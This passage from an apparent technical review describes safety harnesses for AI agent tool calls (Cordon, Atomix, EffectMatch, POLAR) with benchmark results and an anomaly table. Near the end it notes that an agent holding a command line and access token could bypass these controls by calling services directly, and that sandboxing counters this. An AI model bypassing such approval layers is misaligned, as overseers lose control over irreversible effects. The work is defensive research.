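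Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that all ended in a harmful effect when run without protection. Defences modelled on existing methods stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows were built around risks that emerge over several steps, which Cordon's rules are designed to detect, so its perfect score is weaker evidence that it would stop other kinds of mistake. On small sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

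The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when the user approved every flagged action and 23.6 seconds when the user rejected them. Token use fell by about a quarter. Chen and colleagues attribute these savings to stopping harmful runs early, so ordinary tasks probably wouldn't benefit in the same way. Cordon's own processing took up 22 to 23% of the running time, excluding the wait for approval.

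Undoing a failed step took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue in all 15 trials. An ordinary Git reset typically left 73 differences behind, mostly because Git ignores files it isn't tracking, and the agent couldn't continue in any trial.

### Atomix: holding only what nobody can reverse

Delaying every effect can leave an agent stuck. An agent that needs a hotel's confirmation number for its next call can't get one from a booking that is still in an outbox. Atomix, from Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, lets reversible calls to outside services run immediately and holds back irreversible ones. For a trip with a flight, a hotel, a rental car and a confirmation email, it works in four stages:

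1. **Execute.** Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that names the resources a call touches and classifies its effect. The refundable reservations go through at once and return real confirmation numbers. The email waits, and the agent receives a reply that it is queued.
2. **Seal.** When all the calls have returned, the harness closes the list of what the transaction has read and changed. Any later addition aborts the transaction.
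3. **Check the frontiers.** Atomix waits until earlier transactions involving the same resources have finished.
4. **Settle.** If the transaction commits, Atomix sends the email and the reservations stand. If it aborts, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

The third stage prevents agents from acting on outdated information. Each transaction T has a number e(T) that gives its place in the order. Each resource r has a frontier, which rises to e only when all transactions on r with numbers below e have finished. T can commit only when

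frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

Suppose transaction 7 is adding a £50 credit to invoice 1042. Transaction 8 read the invoice before the credit was added and is waiting to charge the customer £240. The frontier holds the charge until transaction 7 has finished. Atomix then detects that the invoice has changed, aborts transaction 8 and schedules a retry, which can charge the correct £190. This works only if the adapter classifies charges as irreversible. If it classifies them as refundable, the customer will already have been charged £240 by the time Atomix detects the change. Atomix would also miss a credit that a colleague entered directly in the accounting system, because it wouldn't go through an adapter.

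Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, injecting a fault into 30% of tool calls. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without duplicates or leftover effects. With six alternatives, including sagas, it completed between 0 and 7%. Restoring the workflow's saved state and replaying it reached 53%, which is effectively tied with Atomix because each method was tested on only 30 tasks.

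In 500 trials where the agent's email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, replaying sent 200 and sagas sent 400. Atomix also sent all 500 emails in trials where sending was correct. Two other methods matched both results, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Atomix adds only microseconds of processing to a call, but waiting can take much longer. Agents that need the same record have to take turns, and one that hangs can delay the others until the harness stops waiting for it. The prototype runs as a single program, so it hasn't shown that the method works across several machines.

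### Comparing the result with what was approved

Holding back an effect requires knowing about it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database reports success, but a trigger (a rule that runs automatically when data change) has also created a notification that nobody approved. This is the same kind of hidden effect as the automatic receipt for invoice 1042.

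Their Effect Commit Contract makes approval apply to the outcome as well as the call. Before the call runs, the application lists every change that the call may leave behind, which is the approved outcome A. A program called EffectMatch then records the actual changes, E, and classifies the result:

- **Exact:** EffectMatch has a complete record of the changes, and E = A.
- **Diverged:** the record is complete, but E ≠ A.
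- **Indeterminate:** EffectMatch can't establish that the record is complete.

For invoice 4711, A contains one change and E contains two, so the result has diverged. The process is:

1. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state and to a single use. If someone blocks the supplier after the approval, the approval no longer works.
2. It runs the update inside a database transaction that is still open, so the trigger runs but nothing is permanent yet.
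3. It compares E with A. If they match, it rechecks the conditions and commits. Here it cancels both the status change and the notification.
4. It saves the decision, so that another program waiting for the invoice to be paid doesn't continue by mistake.

When an outside service can't keep changes pending, EffectMatch can only compare the outcome afterwards. It can then stop later steps, but it can't undo what has already happened.

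For twelve shopping, support and travel tasks, the researchers worked out the permitted outcomes in advance. EffectMatch committed all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs in which an injected fault made the result wrong. In three database tasks, rules that checked only the call accepted all 27 runs with a hidden fault, while EffectMatch rejected them all. Comparing outcomes also avoids rejecting runs that recover from an error. On a larger set of tasks, a rule that rejected any run with a tool error discarded 21 of 618 correct results, while EffectMatch kept all of them.

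The check typically added about a millisecond to tasks in a local simulator. Verifying that no changes could go unobserved raised the time for a small PostgreSQL operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

The main difficulty is writing the list of permitted changes. On the larger set of 206 tasks, Zhang and colleagues took the list from earlier correct runs, but a company won't have a correct run for every new request. The list also has to include side effects that the company wants. If someone set up the notification on purpose but the list omits it, EffectMatch will reject a correct update.

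### Eight ways for a workflow to go wrong

Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways the effects that remain after a workflow can be inconsistent with how it ended, which they call anomalies. The table illustrates each one with a trip. The last two columns give their untested reading of what Atomix and Cordon aim to prevent.

| Anomaly | Example | What could prevent it | Atomix | Cordon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
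| Duplicated effect | A hotel booking times out, the agent repeats it, and both go through | A service that recognises repeats | Partly | Partly |
| Missing effect | A flight booking times out, and the agent wrongly assumes it worked | A reliable way to look up the outcome | No | No |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund without knowing whether the booking went through | Establishing the outcome first | Partly | Partly |
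| Uncompensated residue | The trip is over budget, and the 900 euro flight remains after the hotel is cancelled | A working cancellation, or a hold before purchase | Yes | Yes |
| Premature effect | The agent emails the itinerary before checking the budget | A price quote or a temporary hold | Yes | Partly |
| Contaminated plan | The chosen plan sends guests to a hotel that a rejected plan had reserved and then released | Tracking which effects depend on others | Yes | No |
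| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same booking, and the result depends on which finishes last | Control over the order of changes | Partly | No |
| Phantom compensation | The agent cancels the hotel, but a friend has already bought a ticket to join | Control over who sees the booking, and when | No | No |

"Yes" in the table assumes that the compensations work and that the adapters are correct. Atomix lets developers add a condition that must hold before a transaction commits, such as a limit on the total price. But if the adapter wrongly lists the 900-euro flight as refundable, Atomix buys it before checking the condition and can't get the money back. For the original trip, a price quote would be enough to catch the problem, because it would show that 900 + 700 exceeds 1,500 before the agent books anything.

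### Four limits of the harness

A harness that can only call a tool and read its replies can't handle some of these anomalies. Trofimov and Novikov identify four such limits, which they argue for from their definitions but haven't formally proved.

If a booking times out and the service offers no reliable way to check whether it went through, every way of finishing the job risks a duplicate booking, a missing one, an unwanted one or an undeserved refund. The harness can avoid these risks by waiting, but then the job stays unfinished.

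The harness has no general way to repair a conflict between agents' actions once those actions can't be reversed. If two agents email the same customer different final prices, for example, the harness could only have prevented the conflict by controlling the order in which the agents acted.

Reversing a call doesn't undo what other people have already done in response. If an agent sends a supplier an offer and then withdraws it, the supplier may already have spent money on materials. The harness can delay the offer until the decision is final, but this doesn't work in a negotiation, where the agent has to make an offer to find out how the other side will respond.

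**Several irreversible effects at once.** An agent may need to send a bank transfer through one service and a legal notice through another, and neither should go out without the other. The harness has to release one first, and a crash or lasting failure can then stop the second. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out. Ensuring that both go out or neither does would require both services to support a two-stage process, in which each first guarantees that it can complete its action and then waits for a signal to do so.

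### When the information about a tool is wrong

All these systems need information about tools that MCP's hints can't fully express, such as how to place a temporary hold or look up an outcome. Developers have to write it themselves, and their mistakes weaken the protection.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in Atomix. When emails were wrongly classified, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails it had previously held back. In a separate test, adapters that listed too few of the resources a call touched led to 66 conflicting results in 200 trials. Listing too many resources is safer because it only makes agents wait for each other unnecessarily.

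POLAR blocks a write if nobody has recorded how to reverse it. An incomplete record can still let a harmful call through, for example if the entry for `mark_invoice_paid` omits the automatic receipt.

An agent with a command line and an access token may also be able to bypass these systems by calling a service directly instead of through the adapter. Cordon reduces this risk by running commands in a sandbox that has no network access unless the tool's declaration requires it.

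EffectMatch relies less on a tool's description because it records what the call changes. It refuses to run a database operation if it finds a route for changes that it can neither observe nor block. But its protection depends on a complete record. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately left an unapproved change out of the record, EffectMatch committed the change in all 20 trials.
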